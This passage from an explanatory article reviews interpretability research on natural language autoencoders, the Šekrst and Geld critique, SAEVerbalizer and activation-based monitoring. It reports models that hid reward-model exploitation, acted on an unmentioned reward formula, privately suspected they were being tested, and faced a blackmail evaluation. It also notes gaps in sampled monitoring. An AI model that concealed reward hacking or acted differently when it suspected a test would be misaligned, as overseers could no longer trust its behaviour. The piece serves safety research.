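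This goal does not require readable English, so the two copies could settle on gibberish that only they can decode. Without preparation, they also write nonsense at first, because they have never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address both problems with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads fragments of text and guesses what a language model would be representing at the point where each one breaks off. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the verbaliser's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the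 reconstructions improved.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E the average over many texts. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the round trip gives 0.15, for example, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

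### Rhymes, Russian and invented details

A high FVE could still come from a hidden code within ordinary-looking English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstructing the activations from them. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in what the words mean.

They then tested whether the explanations have anything to do with what the model writes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". Explanations of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited one of them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor,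 took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text did nothing in Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer in which earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

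The most persuasive case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, for reasons nobody understood. Explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and in one conversation even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing the drink to champagne made no difference. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. An oracle might have confirmed the suspicion, but only if someone had thought to ask about it.

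The explanations also contain much that is invented. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme are true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that name a person or thing and 24% for claims that give a specific detail. Most false claims are at least loosely related to the text.

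More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are false. Repetition is a better guide. Claims that also appear in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers read explanations for recurring themes. They add that because the verbaliser is a full language model, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain and include them in its explanations.

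### Whether a good reconstruction makes a text true

A reader can catch an invented chronicle by checking the passage, but there is no such text for checking a statement about what the model is planning or believes. The method is attractive because it produces statements of this kind, yet Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training does nothing to make them true.

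The score of a text z depends only on the distance between the activation h and R(z), the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. Two texts that produce the same vector therefore get the same score, even if one is true and the other false. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half to produce a vector close to h. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Reconstruction tests whether the text as a whole identifies the state, but not whether the second half describes the state's role correctly.

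The deletion experiment does not settle this. True claims did matter more than false ones, but all the deleted claims were about the input text, as Šekrst and Geld point out, so none of them described what a state does. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if wording is rewarded for helping the reconstructor produce a vector close to the right one, whether or not the wording is true.

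*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one autoencoder normally and another whose warm start used explanations that Claude had deliberately made false. During the training that followed the warm start, the first autoencoder's FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 and the second's from 0.33 to 0.68. Yet a judge model found 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims implausible, meaning false as statements about the text.

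A likely reason is that even the false explanations nearly always quoted the last word correctly. When the experimenters trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each normal explanation, which describes the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of an explanation may therefore contribute little to the score, so it could become less accurate without lowering the score much. In the normally trained autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

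Training removes irrelevant text much more effectively than false text. When the experimenters had Claude work a love of Carthage into all its warm-start explanations, mentions of Carthage dropped to 0.6% within 200 steps, because they took up space without helping to identify anything. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder is far more accurate than any of these, so the figures for Qwen shouldn't be applied to it. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder that was almost always wrong, so FVE evidently doesn't show which of two autoencoders is more truthful.

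Šekrst and Geld also worry about readers who see only the fluent text. They acknowledge that the technical paper is careful and recommends independent checks. They direct much of their criticism at Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, *Natural language autoencoders*, which presented the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Editing the text and watching the model

The best reply is that an explanation can also be tested in a way that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. In the rhyme experiment, the subject model wrote the new ending. If the edited words had been unconnected to anything the model uses, the rhyme should have stayed the same.

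That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but explanations of its activation at the end of the formula did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the model must have made some use of the altered information about rewards.

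Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words have an effect, but say that the evidence comes from the steering and does not support the reconstruction score. They also suggest that adding the vector may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt that says even numbers lose points. This would show that the state affects the choice of number, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain kind of answer, because adding the vector could affect any of the three.

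Adding the "mouse minus rabbit" vector might change the rhyme even if the original explanation had been wrong about the plan. Replacing the activation is a stricter test because the edited text must then represent the whole state, and in Opus 4.6 the replacement failed. The number experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

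Editing works best where people can say in advance what should follow from a correct description, as a rhyme should follow from a plan to rhyme. The consequences of "the model suspects a test", one of the things Anthropic most wants to detect, are much less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled explanations from transcripts of 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts had an explanation that referred to being tested, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced such a suspicion. The share fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they steered the model with a vector taken from a prompt in which the model was told it was being tested.

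Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. This is a natural explanation of the results with the rewritten prompts. It is harder to apply to the steering, because the steering vector came from an explicit statement about testing, but the steering still doesn't show that the state is a belief.

One experiment had a known answer because it used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that grades answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew about these flaws. Agents that could read explanations sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. They prompted the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and found explanations that described the habit as a known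 bias of reward models. SAE latents revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

Here a statement about why the model acted was correct. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it already had the knowledge in its weights and may have drawn some of it from there rather than from the activation. The text from an autoencoder that read a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

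Šekrst and Geld propose running the editing test routinely. A report would list the words that identify a state separately from those that describe what it does. A program would then edit each statement about the state's role. If the reconstruction barely changed, the program would mark the statement as unverified. Otherwise, it would steer the model with the difference and check the output. This could filter out statements that have no effect, but someone would still have to decide what output would disprove each remaining statement.

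### Writing a label from a latent's vector

The same technique of inserting a vector into a language model can also produce labels for units. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label SAE latents without collecting any examples of the text that activates them. The explainer gets a fixed prompt and the latent's output direction, v. At one layer, the program changes the activation at each of several token positions in the prompt:

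h → h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The researchers freeze the layers up to this point so that the direction keeps its meaning, and train the later layers to write the latent's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, after a judge model has removed those that the latent's top-activating examples don't support well.

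The best version was Gemma 3 27B trained on 48,000 labelled latents. A judge compared its labels for latents outside the training set with Neuronpedia's. The labels agreed for 52.3% of latents whose reference labels were good enough for training, and for 56.1% of those that met a stricter standard. Agreement was 80.5% for latents near the start of the SAE's list, which belong to the inner groups of this Matryoshka SAE. Without training, the same model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's at most 2.5% of the time.

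The trained explainer also worked on a smaller SAE for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. Inserting two directions together could produce a combined label. For example, a latent for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee gave "love of coffee". The explainer therefore seems to read the vectors to some extent rather than recall a stored label for each.

Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid the superficial labels that come from looking at examples. Once trained, the method needs no examples, but it learned from Neuronpedia's labels, which another model had inferred from top-activating text. It can therefore repeat any recurring fault in those labels, such as neglecting what a latent does to the output, and the repeated fault would still count as agreement with Neuronpedia.

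Scoring new labels by how well they match reference labels may penalise some that are better. Neuronpedia labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activation was always on the word "forever", and the new label was "forever". The explainer that He and colleagues trained avoids this problem because its reward did not depend on matching a reference label.

### Reliability in monitoring

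Anthropic has nonetheless moved towards putting activations into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs on deployed models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

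Besides inventing details, natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation they explain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Monitoring a long transcript therefore requires sampling, which can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, explicit suspicion of an evaluation appeared more often in the model's responses than in the sampled explanations. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each response of several thousand. When they checked the tokens right beside the sentence expressing the suspicion, the explanations there did not mention it either.
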